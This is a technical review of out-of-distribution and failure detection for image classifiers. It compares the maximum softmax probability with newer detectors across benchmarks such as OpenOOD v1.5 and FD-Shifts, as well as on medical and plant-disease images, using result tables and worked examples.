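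If the weight vectors had equal lengths and were evenly spread, as in Pearce and colleagues' ideal geometry, the formula would reduce to a constant times 1 − (p₁² + … + pₙ²), which ranks inputs in the same order as the Gini score. The method adds the similarity between classes and a partial normalisation of the features. It sets the strength of that normalisation by masking logits of familiar images to imitate unfamiliar ones, so it needs no outliers. The reported gains over earlier methods average 1.63% in AUROC and 2.30% in FPR95, with about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass.

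## Why did it become the reference point, and do newer detectors beat it on shared benchmarks?

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) became the standard baseline largely because it is easy to include in a comparison. A trained classifier already outputs softmax probabilities, so the MSP needs no retraining, tuning or out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Hendrycks and Gimpel also supplied a test procedure that others could reuse. *OpenOOD v1.5* still uses their two metrics, AUROC and AUPR, and adds FPR95.

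The MSP works with any model that has a softmax output, including some that aren't classifiers. *OpenOOD v1.5* applies it to a network that estimates a person's age from a photo of their face. The network assigns softmax probabilities to the ages from 0 to 100, then averages the ages weighted by those probabilities. The MSP needed no changes, but its AUROC was only 58.4% against textures and a worse-than-chance 39.7% against scenes.

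Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper had "out-of-distribution" in its title, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017, when the paper's final version appeared. Salehi and colleagues, including Hendrycks, list the maximum softmax probability (MSP) first in their survey's table of OOD detection methods. Four of the nine methods in that table use the MSP as their final score: the baseline itself, ODIN, outlier exposure, and a method that adds a self-supervised task during training.

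Researchers still measure new work against the MSP in 2026. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) uses it as the reference point for detectors on photographs of plant diseases. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) compares it with seven other scores on specialised image collections.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

Results are hard to compare when papers use different test data. *OpenOOD v1.5* surveys the test settings of more than 100 papers from leading conferences and finds no consistent choice of datasets. Its benchmark fixes the test data for four sets of familiar images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the full 1,000-class ImageNet, and ImageNet-200, a subset that takes less computation.

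For each CIFAR dataset, the near group contains the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet. The far group contains MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. These groups exclude 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 scenes because their content overlaps with the CIFAR classes.

For ImageNet, the near group consists of SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-selected images. The far group consists of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a set of photographs from the Open Images collection.

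Researchers who use the benchmark choose a detector's settings on separate validation images. The test data contains none of the unfamiliar classes used for validation or as outliers in training. The CIFAR and ImageNet-200 results are averages over three training runs of a ResNet-18. The ImageNet results come from a single pretrained ResNet-50.

### Large gains on far images, small gains on near ones

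The table shows AUROCs for the MSP and eight other detectors that need no retraining. Two of them, ReAct and ASH, are mentioned here for the first time. ReAct caps unusually large feature values, and ASH removes most of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
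| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

The largest gains over the MSP are on out-of-distribution (OOD) images that are far from ImageNet. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports ImageNet results for 18 other post-hoc detectors, and 14 of them beat the MSP on far-OOD images, with ASH ahead by more than 10 points. On near-OOD images, only six of the 18 beat the MSP, and ASH's lead shrinks to about 2 points. On the near-OOD images for ImageNet-200, temperature scaling is the only post-hoc method that beats the MSP, by 0.35 points.

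The pattern on CIFAR-100 is similar. The maximum logit beats the MSP by less than a point on near images (81.1% against 80.3%). On far images, a modified Mahalanobis distance that also accounts for a background score reaches 82.9%, against 77.8% for the MSP.

No detector does best on every dataset. ASH has the highest AUROCs on ImageNet but does much worse than the MSP on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours does well on CIFAR-10 but scores 5 points below the MSP on out-of-distribution images that resemble ImageNet's. A detector chosen for its results on one dataset could therefore do worse than the baseline on another.

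Methods that change the training do better on small datasets. LogitNorm, which trains the network on logit vectors scaled to a fixed length, reaches 92.3% on near and 96.7% on far out-of-distribution images for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it reaches 91.5% on far images but 74.6% on near images, which is lower than MSP achieves with an ordinary network.

Outlier exposure reaches 94.8% on near images for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it beats the MSP by 8 points on near images but by less than 4 on far ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* attributes the strong near result to the outliers, which resemble the Tiny ImageNet photographs in the near group but show different kinds of object. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure gains 1.5 points on near images and loses about a point on far ones. The benchmark has no result for it on the full ImageNet because outliers that didn't overlap with the test data were hard to find.

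These results date from 2023, so they don't include the newest detectors.

### The ranking also depends on the classifier

ASH and ReAct, the two leading detectors on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, do much worse with vision transformers. The modified Mahalanobis distance does better with transformers than with ResNets. The transformers in this test were about 5 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 but not noticeably better at OOD detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* suggests that most post-hoc detectors suit convolutional networks because researchers designed them for those networks.

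Data augmentation, which alters training images to make them more varied, can also change how detectors compare. One such method, AugMix, raises the MSP's AUROC on near ImageNet images from 76.0% to 77.5%, but raises ASH's from 78.2% to 82.2%, more than doubling ASH's lead. RegMixup, which adds blends of two images to the training data, instead favors the MSP on ImageNet-200, raising its AUROC from 83.3% to 84.1% while lowering ASH's from 82.4% to 79.4%.

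The MSP, the maximum logit and ReAct add little time to an ordinary forward pass, while methods such as nearest neighbours and ASH can take orders of magnitude longer in the benchmark's timings. Nearest neighbours also stores features of the training images, which *OpenOOD v1.5* identifies as a privacy risk.

### Test images that favour one detector

Some popular test sets make detection too easy. The resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN that Liang and colleagues used to test ODIN contain obvious artifacts from the resizing, so a detector can separate them from CIFAR images without recognising that the objects are new. *OpenOOD v1.5* leaves these sets out and doesn't tune ODIN on test images. Both changes may help explain why ODIN does worse than the MSP on CIFAR-10 in this benchmark, after beating it by wide margins in its original tests.

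ImageNet-O has the opposite bias, against the MSP, because its makers selected images that a ResNet-50 with the MSP detector handled badly. A new detector that beats the MSP there may not beat it on images chosen another way.

In the first version of OpenOOD, some categories appeared in both the training outliers and the test images. A network trained on those outliers had already seen examples of the classes that were supposed to be unfamiliar, so the test became ordinary supervised classification.

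### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar set

An image from a new dataset can still show a familiar object. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023), cited by Balachandran, found that more than half the images in some widely used OOD sets for ImageNet contain objects from the trained classes. They made NINCO as a cleaner replacement.

Suppose a share c of the OOD test set consists of familiar images that no score can tell from the rest of the familiar data. These images contribute an AUROC of 50%, so the measured value is

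measured AUROC = (1 − c) × true AUROC + c × 50%.

With c = 50%, a detector with a true AUROC of 95% scores 72.5%, and one with a true AUROC of 80% scores 65%. The gap between them shrinks from 15 points to 7.5, and even a perfect detector can't score above 75%. Contamination can also reverse a ranking if one detector flags the familiar images for an irrelevant reason, such as clutter, because the benchmark counts those flags as correct.

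A related mistake is to train a model on a class and then use that class as out-of-distribution test data, as happened with the office memos in Balachandran's audit. Retraining without the memos raised the detector's AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. He also confirmed the cause without retraining, by testing the original model on advertisements, which it had never trained on, and getting an AUROC of 93.6%.

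Retraining without the memos also raised the Mahalanobis distance detector's result from 55.5% to 93.7% and the nearest-neighbour detector's from 63.4% to 92.4%. The audit didn't include the MSP, but it would probably fail the same test, because a classifier trained on memos would probably be confident about them.

Balachandran proposes a check for this error that doesn't require retraining the main network. A test set is suspect if a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups separates them almost perfectly, but every detector fitted only to familiar data has an AUROC below 65%. In a controlled experiment, the check flagged 18 of 20 test sets with a deliberate leak and one of 32 clean ones.

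He applied the check to 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data. It flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which he considers hard rather than leaked. Benchmarks that take their unfamiliar images from other datasets therefore seem to avoid this mistake.

### Familiar objects that look different

Most benchmarks use only ordinary test images as familiar data, so they don't penalise a detector for rejecting blurred or stylised pictures of known objects. The "full-spectrum" test in *OpenOOD v1.5* adds three kinds of covariate shift to ImageNet: corrupted images, images in other styles, and a newly collected set of photographs. A detector has to accept all of these while rejecting new classes.

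The table shows how the AUROC changes for the MSP and two other post-hoc scores. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient at the last layer, and SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

| Detector | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
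| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

The MSP beats both on near images in the standard test but falls slightly behind them in the full-spectrum test. MOS, which trains the classifier with its classes sorted into groups, has the smallest drop on near images, from 72.9% to 66.2%. It is 3 points behind the MSP in the standard test and 5 points ahead in the full-spectrum test.

The full-spectrum test counts every rejected picture of a known object as an error, even if the classifier mislabels it. The ResNet-50 labelled 54.4% of the enlarged familiar set correctly, compared with 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet images, so many of the altered images with a low MSP were probably misclassified. Rejecting those images helps avoid wrong predictions, although it is a mistake when the aim is to find new classes.

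### Other training losses

The MSP is usually tested on networks trained with cross-entropy, so another loss might make confidence a better signal. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compares four losses under the OpenOOD rules, with five training runs each. The losses are cross-entropy; prototype loss, which pulls images towards a central point for their class; triplet loss, which pulls images of one class together and pushes other classes away; and average precision loss, which trains the network to rank the right examples highest.

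Cross-entropy was the most consistent. It had the highest AUROCs on ImageNet-200, at 83.5% on near images and 91.2% on far ones. Triplet loss was slightly better on CIFAR-10, with 88.9% against 88.2% on near images and 92.3% against 91.0% on far ones. But on ImageNet-200 it reached only 74.4% on near images, and its classification accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 86.7% for cross-entropy.

The triplet-loss networks were scored by distance to the nearest training image, while the cross-entropy networks were scored by entropy, which did better than the MSP on validation data for all three datasets. The study therefore supports softmax scores in general as a default for networks trained with cross-entropy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss or test the MSP itself.

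### Specialised image collections

CIFAR and ImageNet contain many kinds of photograph, but a classifier in use may receive only tissue slides or satellite images. Yang, Kar and colleagues argue that training on such a narrow domain makes it harder for the classifier to distinguish that domain from everything else. The features that identify a picture as a tissue slide are the same for every class, so they don't help classification, and training tends to discard them.

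They illustrate this with a linear model of two classes. Each input is

x = y × a + s,

where y is the class label (1 or −1), a is the direction that separates the classes, and s contains everything unrelated to the label. Training with a penalty on large weights has an optimal solution that keeps only the part of x along a. If one input has the coordinates (2, 0) and another has (2, 50), and only the first coordinate matters for the classes, the model computes the same features for both. The second input may be far from all the training data, but its MSP is identical to the first one's.

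To test this on real images, they trained networks on eight specialised datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images, food, rocks and clothing. They withheld about a third of the classes from training and used them as unfamiliar classes from the same domain. The other unfamiliar images came from different domains, such as digits, textures and chest X-rays. These are the average AUROCs for a ResNet-50:

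| Detector | Other domains | New classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.0% | 73.0% |
| Energy | 81.7% | 72.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.4% | 72.2% |
| ViM | 90.8% | 73.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.2% | 72.4% |

On new classes from the same domain, the MSP is within a point of the best score in the table. On other domains, it is 10 points behind the Mahalanobis distance, which is one of the weakest detectors on ImageNet in the OpenOOD results. The features of these networks evidently contain some information about the domain that is missing from the logits.

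Yang, Kar and colleagues try to preserve more of that information by having the network also predict features from DINOv2, a model pretrained on a broad range of images. They first remove the parts of those features that distinguish the classes. The method raised the MSP's AUROC to 84.3% on other domains and 76.6% on new classes. The Mahalanobis distance gained more, reaching 95.6% and 77.6%.

### Plant diseases

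Shah trained a ResNet-18 on 8,527 photographs of apple leaves in five classes, four diseases and healthy leaves. Averaged over the classes, its accuracy was 93.4%. The unfamiliar images were cars, textures and flowers, and the table shows the AUROCs:

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy score, same network | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
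| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Fine-tuning with an energy loss and outliers | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |

The MSP was no better than chance at detecting cars, even though they look nothing like leaves to a person. The energy score performed only slightly differently from the MSP and did slightly worse on flowers, although Shah describes it as a meaningful improvement. Changing the training helped much more than switching to the energy score.

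The separate outputs were trained without unfamiliar images, while outlier exposure and the energy loss both used 1,600 training images from ImageNet-O. Each separate output estimates whether the photograph belongs to one class, so all five can be low at once, unlike softmax probabilities.

Shah's main text gives the MSP's AUROC on flowers as 58%, but the table gives 41.5%. Reversing the sign of the score would turn 41.5% into 58.5%, which may explain the discrepancy, but both values are poor. On the same untuned network, the distance to the five nearest training images separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 81%, so the hidden features contained useful information that the softmax probabilities did not show.

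## Does anything catch a classifier's own mistakes better?

The benchmarks in the previous section measure how well a score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Many scores that beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP) at this task do worse than the MSP at catching a classifier's mistakes on familiar images. Some methods do reduce the number of accepted errors, but often by making the classifier more accurate rather than by ranking its predictions better.

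### Scoring failures instead of outliers

Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts, a benchmark in which a detector should reject wrong predictions and accept right ones, wherever the images come from. They argue that researchers usually justify out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a way to stop classifiers from failing silently, but then test whether a detector can recognise unfamiliar data.

Their example is a classifier that tells apes from bears. Suppose it correctly labels an ape of a breed that was missing from its training data. To test a detector using outlier labels, someone must decide whether the new breed is an outlier, and there is no clear answer. Testing it on failures requires only the correct label. The detector should accept this prediction because it is correct, and should reject the prediction if the classifier labels an ordinary ape "bear".

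FD-Shifts uses six image collections and three kinds of test besides ordinary test images:

- New subclasses or sources, where the correct label is still among the trained classes. Examples are tissue slides from new hospitals (CAMELYON-17), wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), and new subclasses of 13 broad ImageNet categories (BREEDS).
- Corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths.
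- New classes, which come either from another dataset or from classes withheld during training.

The main metric is AURC, the error rate on accepted inputs averaged over all thresholds. Every accepted image of a new class counts as an error.

The table shows AURC × 1,000 for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, so 70.2 means an average error rate of 7.02%. The columns contain different shares of failures, so values are comparable only within a column. ConfidNet is a learned confidence score, explained below.

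| Score | Ordinary images | New subclasses | Corrupted images | New classes: CIFAR-10 | New classes: SVHN | New classes: TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.2 | 230 | 289 | 312 | 533 | 321 |
| Maximum logit | 87.6 | 233 | 312 | 318 | 544 | 270 |
| ConfidNet | 72.7 | 232 | 290 | 321 | 552 | 285 |
| MSP averaged over dropout samples | 67.0 | 217 | 269 | 311 | 546 | 318 |

On ordinary images, the MSP does better than the maximum logit (70.2 against 87.6, where lower is better). With TinyImageNet as the new classes, the maximum logit does better (270 against 321). The overall level of the logits helps identify these new objects but worsens the ranking of familiar images. The MSP is still slightly better, however, when the new dataset is CIFAR-10 or SVHN. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, the maximum logit does better than the MSP on all three new datasets and worse on ordinary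 images.

The size of the gap on ordinary images is uncertain because the same paper's table on rounding errors lists 77.4 for the MSP instead of 70.2. With that value, the MSP would still beat the maximum logit but would lose to ConfidNet.

The Mahalanobis distance shows a similar trade-off. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, it did better than the MSP when TinyImageNet supplied the new classes, scoring 222 against 255. It did worse on ordinary images, scoring 21.4 against 14.2, and on CIFAR-100's new subclasses, where its average error rate was more than double the MSP's (158 against 70.0).

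Jaeger and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested consistently beats the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures, though a method can do better in a particular setting. On the CAMELYON tissue slides, for example, DeepGamblers, which trains the classifier together with an option to abstain, beat the MSP with an AURC of 4.08 against 10.1. On slides from new hospitals, it did much worse than the MSP, at 218 against 143.

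### Two different softmax baselines

The "softmax baselines" in that conclusion are the plain MSP and Monte Carlo dropout. The plain MSP needs one pass through the network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterwards, runs the same image many times (50 in this study), and averages the probabilities. The detector then uses the largest average probability as its confidence score.

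Averaging can also change which class has the largest probability, so it can change the classifier's accuracy as well as its confidence. It made the classifier more accurate on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. A lower AURC for the averaged MSP is therefore not evidence that the plain MSP ranks errors well.

Averaging doesn't always help, as these results show:

| Test images | Network | Plain MSP | Averaged MSP |
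|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, ordinary | Convolutional | 62.3 | 52.6 |
| Wildlife, new locations | Vision transformer | 70.6 | 145 |
| Tissue, ordinary | Convolutional | 10.1 | 6.93 |
| Tissue, new hospitals | Convolutional | 143 | 151 |
| Tissue, new hospitals | Vision transformer | 62.5 | 304 |

On tissue from new hospitals, averaging raised the vision transformer's AURC almost fivefold, so someone who read only that "softmax baselines" performed best could choose the wrong baseline.

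Competing methods also look better when the baselines are separated. ConfidNet beat the plain MSP on both tissue tests and all five CIFAR-10 tests, although some of the margins were tiny. It did much worse on ordinary wildlife photographs, with an AURC of 143 against 62.3. The tissue results varied a lot between training runs, so Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs for them instead of their usual five.

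### Medical images

Errors on familiar inputs matter especially in medicine, because most images a hospital system receives come from the kind of scanner and patient it was built for. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six datasets of colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal organs, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinas. The smallest dataset had 780 images, and the largest had more than 42,000 in its test set alone.

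They measured the AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors, and the share of errors a detector accepts when it accepts 80% of the correct predictions. They trained all the networks with dropout, including the one behind the plain softmax score. Some earlier comparisons had used dropout only for the competing method, which mixed the effect of the training with the effect of the score.

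No method consistently beat the softmax score across the datasets. The methods tested included ConfidNet, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles, and two methods that sample several plausible sets of weights. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other network designs for ensembles and the methods that need less compute, and got the same result.

TrustScore divides the distance from an image to the nearest training example of any other class by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. If the nearest cat is 2 away and the nearest dog is 6 away, a "cat" prediction scores 3. The score worked well on several datasets but did clearly worse than softmax on kidney cells and chest X-rays. In those networks, the features of different classes overlapped more, so the distances carried less information about the label.

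The softmax score is only a partial safeguard. Its AUROC was above 75% on all six datasets, well above chance, but on most of them it still missed many errors at a false alarm rate of 20%. Bernhardt and colleagues advise hospitals to test a detector on their own task before relying on it.

### Can a network learn how confident to be?

ConfidNet addresses a weakness of the MSP. When a classifier is wrong, the MSP is the probability of the wrong class. If the classifier gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.60 for "dog" and 0.40 for "cat", the MSP is 0.60. The probability of the true class, 0.40, would be a better warning. The prediction must be right if that probability is above 0.50 and wrong if it is below 1/n, where n is the number of classes.

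Nobody knows the true class of a new image, so this score can't be computed directly. ConfidNet is a small extra network that estimates it:

1. Train the classifier as usual.
2. For each training image, look up the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.
3. Train the extra network to predict that number from the classifier's hidden features.
4. For a new image, use the prediction as the confidence score.

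ConfidNet doesn't change the classifier's labels, so it can improve only how predictions are ranked by confidence. A likely difficulty is that an accurate classifier makes few mistakes on its own training images, which leaves ConfidNet few examples of low true-class probability to learn from.

Jaeger and colleagues confirmed the original finding that ConfidNet has a higher AUROC for errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than the MSP averaged over Monte Carlo dropout samples. But the averaged MSP had the lower, and so better, AURC on both datasets, at 5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10 and 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100. AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy, and dropout averaging led to fewer errors.

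Other learned scores have had a related problem. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) cites an experiment by Feng and colleagues on classifiers trained to output their own abstention score. Ignoring that score after training and using the same classifier's MSP gave better results. The special training had helped the classifier, but the extra output was unnecessary.

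### Ensembles and flatter minima

In Bernhardt and colleagues' tests, ensembles of three networks raised accuracy from 90.2% to 92.1% on abdominal organs and from 66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells, but did not consistently raise the AUROC for detecting errors. This agrees with earlier work cited by Cattelan and Silva suggesting that ensembles may simply be better classifiers, with no special ability to measure uncertainty.

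An ensemble can reduce accepted errors by raising accuracy, even if AUROC doesn't change. Suppose the AUROC for kidney cells stays at 85% while accuracy rises from 66.3% to 68.2%. By the formula given earlier, AUGRC, which counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs, improves from 0.090 to 0.083. An ensemble may also correct the least confident mistakes and leave the confident ones, which makes the remaining errors harder to detect. These benefits require running several networks.

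Zhu and colleagues (2022) proposed training networks to reach flatter minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss, to widen the gap in confidence between right and wrong predictions. The aim is to rank predictions better by confidence, but retraining also produces a different classifier, so its accuracy has to be checked separately.

Bernhardt and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about flat minima by testing SWAG, which averages the weights from successive training steps and samples new weights around that average. Averaging weights this way tends to produce flatter minima. SWAG improved classification on five of the six medical datasets, most clearly on breast ultrasound, where accuracy rose from 74.0% to 79.2%, but it didn't consistently rank errors better than the softmax score. Because SWAG also samples weights, this is an imperfect test of flat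 minima.

Methods that improve calibration can make confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above mistakes. Ao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet with ordinary cross-entropy and with four losses meant to improve calibration. All four lowered the calibration error but raised the AURC. With label smoothing, the AURC rose from 0.1287 to 0.1315 even though accuracy rose from 64.8% to 65.5%, so the ranking must have worsened. The two versions of focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently, also reduced accuracy. The differences are small, but they are in the same direction as those in Xia and colleagues' larger experiments on label smoothing.

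### Repairing a broken confidence score

Some of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers are bad at ranking their own predictions by how likely they are to be correct. Cattelan and Silva examined one of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL. When it accepted only the predictions with the highest MSP, its error rate never fell below 5%, however many images it rejected. At strict thresholds, rejecting more images raised the error rate.

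They fixed this without retraining, by computing a different score from the same logits:

score = (z_max − μ) / ‖z − μ‖ₚ,

where μ is the average logit. The denominator measures the size of the centred logits. It raises their absolute values to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root, so a larger p gives more weight to the largest logits. With this score, the classifier could keep its error rate at 2% while accepting 55.3% of the images.

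An example with 1,000 classes shows how the repair works. Suppose a first image has a top logit of 5 and all the other logits are 0. A second image has logits of 5 and 4.5 for its top two classes and −5 for the rest. The classifier has a clear favourite for the first image and is close to a tie for the second, but the MSP ranks them the other way round:

| Score | Clear favourite | Near tie |
|---|---|---|
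| MSP | 12.9% | 60.5% |
| MSP at a temperature of 0.2 | over 99.99% | 92.4% |
| Normalised maximum logit, p = 5 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The MSP is low for the first image because 87% of the probability is spread thinly across 999 unlikely classes. Cattelan and Silva think that many modern classifiers are underconfident in this way. They suspect that the causes are label smoothing and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. They note that Zhu and colleagues had already found that both techniques harm error detection. Lowering the temperature and normalising the logits both reduce the influence of the unlikely classes.

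With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, as it does here, though Bernhardt and colleagues write that it leaves failure detection unaffected.

Cattelan and Silva compared scores using a normalised AURC, which divides the excess AURC by the excess that a random ranking would have. A perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores about 1. The six predictions used earlier to explain AURC would score 0.17. The table compares EfficientNet-V2-XL with VGG16, an older and less accurate network:

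| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature chosen for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature chosen for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Normalised maximum logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalisation removed 62% of the MSP's excess. On VGG16, it made the ranking slightly worse, and no alternative was noticeably better than the MSP. Across 84 ImageNet classifiers, the alternatives gave considerable gains for 58, and the MSP worked best for the other 26. A designer can tell which group a classifier belongs to by testing both scores on labelled held-out images. Fewer than 500 such images were enough to choose p for ImageNet.

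Once each classifier used the better of the two scores, its AURC depended almost entirely on its accuracy. Logit normalisation therefore improves the confidence ranking without changing the classifier. It also removes the apparent conflict between a network's accuracy and its ability to detect its own mistakes.

Normalisation also helped on corrupted images, even though Cattelan and Silva chose p on clean ones. A ResNet-50 was right on 80.8% of ordinary ImageNet images but only 58.9% of moderately corrupted ones. To be right on 80.8% of the corrupted images it accepted, the model could accept 52.3% of them using the MSP, or 58.6% using the normalised score.

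All these comparisons date from 2022 and 2023, so they don't rule out that a newer method ranks errors better.

### Why one score struggles with both tasks

A system in use will receive both ambiguous familiar images and unfamiliar ones, and it should avoid labelling either wrongly. Xia and Bouganis therefore require a detector to separate correctly classified familiar images from everything else in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022). It does no harm if the detector confuses a misclassified cat with an unfamiliar airplane, because the system should reject both.

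Whether a new detector is an improvement depends on whether it should reject misclassified inputs as well as OOD ones. Suppose one detector gives a score of 10 to a correctly classified cat, 4 to a misclassified cat and 5 to an airplane. A second detector gives them 10, 8 and 5. The second is better at OOD detection because both cats score above the airplane. But with a threshold of 7, the first rejects the misclassified cat and the airplane, while the second accepts the misclassified cat.

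Xia and Bouganis found this pattern with the energy score. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and measured how well several scores separated correct predictions from errors and from nine collections of unfamiliar images. These are the AUROCs:

| Score | Errors against correct predictions | Unfamiliar images against correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 92.1% |
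| ViM | 80.6% | 92.3% |
| GradNorm | 60.2% | 85.2% |
| Size of the feature vector | 48.1% | 78.2% |
| Residual | 47.6% | 58.5% |

Compared with the MSP, the energy score is about one point better at detecting unfamiliar images but more than eight points worse at detecting errors. On iNaturalist photographs, it didn't separate unfamiliar images from correct predictions any better than the MSP. Its ordinary OOD result was better there because it gave misclassified familiar images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones.

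The likely reason is that softmax probabilities are trained to estimate which label is right. Scores that use the level of the logits or the size of the features measure something else. The scores in the last two rows are close to chance at detecting errors because they don't use the class weights.

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis combine two scores so that the second matters only when it is unusually low. They call the method SIRC, short for Softmax Information Retaining Combination. With the MSP as the main score, the formula is

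C = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−b(s − a))),

where s is a feature score that tends to be lower for unfamiliar images, such as the size of the feature vector or the negative of ViM's residual. A higher C means more confidence. The constants come from familiar images alone: a is the mean of s minus three standard deviations, and b is one divided by the standard deviation.

For a typical familiar image, the exponential is only about 0.05, so C ranks predictions in nearly the same order as the MSP. As s falls far below its usual range, the exponential grows quickly:

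| MSP | Feature score s | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | average | −0.105 |
| 0.80 | average | −0.210 |
| 0.90 | 3 standard deviations below average | −0.200 |
| 0.90 | 6 standard deviations below average | −2.109 |
| 0.99 | 6 standard deviations below average | −0.211 |

An image with an MSP of 0.99 and very strange features therefore ranks just below an ordinary image with an MSP of 0.80.

With the residual as the second score, SIRC raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar images from 91.0% to 92.6%, while the AUROC for detecting errors fell by less than 0.2 points. Most of the gain came from images with unusual visual patterns. The AUROC rose from 89.3% to 98.2% on random noise and from 92.9% to 96.0% on textures. It did not improve on new classes similar to the trained ones.

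SIRC also performs only slightly worse when the second score is useless. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual was worse than chance. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, ViM, which adds the residual to the energy, accepted about 30 percentage points more of these images than energy alone. A version of SIRC that uses entropy in place of the MSP accepted less than one point more than entropy alone.

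### The best possible rule

SIRC's formula is a practical design, not the solution to a stated problem. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the rule that minimises the total cost when a system must deal with both errors and unfamiliar inputs. They assign a cost to each kind of bad decision:

- c_in for rejecting a familiar input,
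- c_out for accepting an unfamiliar input,
- 1 − c_in − c_out for accepting a familiar input with the wrong label.

Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs at x, and let m(x) be the true probability of the most likely class, given that x is familiar. Accepting the prediction at x contributes

(1 − c_in − c_out) × p_in(x) × (1 − m(x)) + c_out × p_out(x)

to the total cost, and rejecting it contributes c_in × p_in(x). The system should reject whenever accepting costs more. Dividing both sides by p_in(x) gives the rule:

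reject if (1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − m(x)) + c_out × p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in.

The first term is the chance of a wrong label, which 1 − MSP estimates. The second is the density ratio, which measures how much more typical the input is of the unfamiliar source than of the training data. If c_out is zero, the second term disappears and the rule reduces to Chow's. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, the first term disappears and the rule depends only on the density ratio.

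Suppose c_in and c_out are both 0.2, which leaves 0.6 for an accepted error. The classifier's probabilities are exact, and it labels two photographs:

| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Density ratio, unfamiliar to familiar | 3 | 0.1 |
| Error term | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 |
| Unfamiliarity term | 0.2 × 3 = 0.60 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| Total | 0.63 | 0.14 |
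| Best decision (limit 0.2) | reject | accept |

The MSP ranks A above B, so no threshold on it can reject A and accept B. A threshold of 0.90 gets both decisions wrong. With these costs, the rule is equivalent to an MSP threshold that changes with the input:

threshold = 2/3 + (density ratio)/3.

For B, the threshold is 0.70, and the MSP of 0.80 passes. For A, it is 1.67, which no probability can reach.

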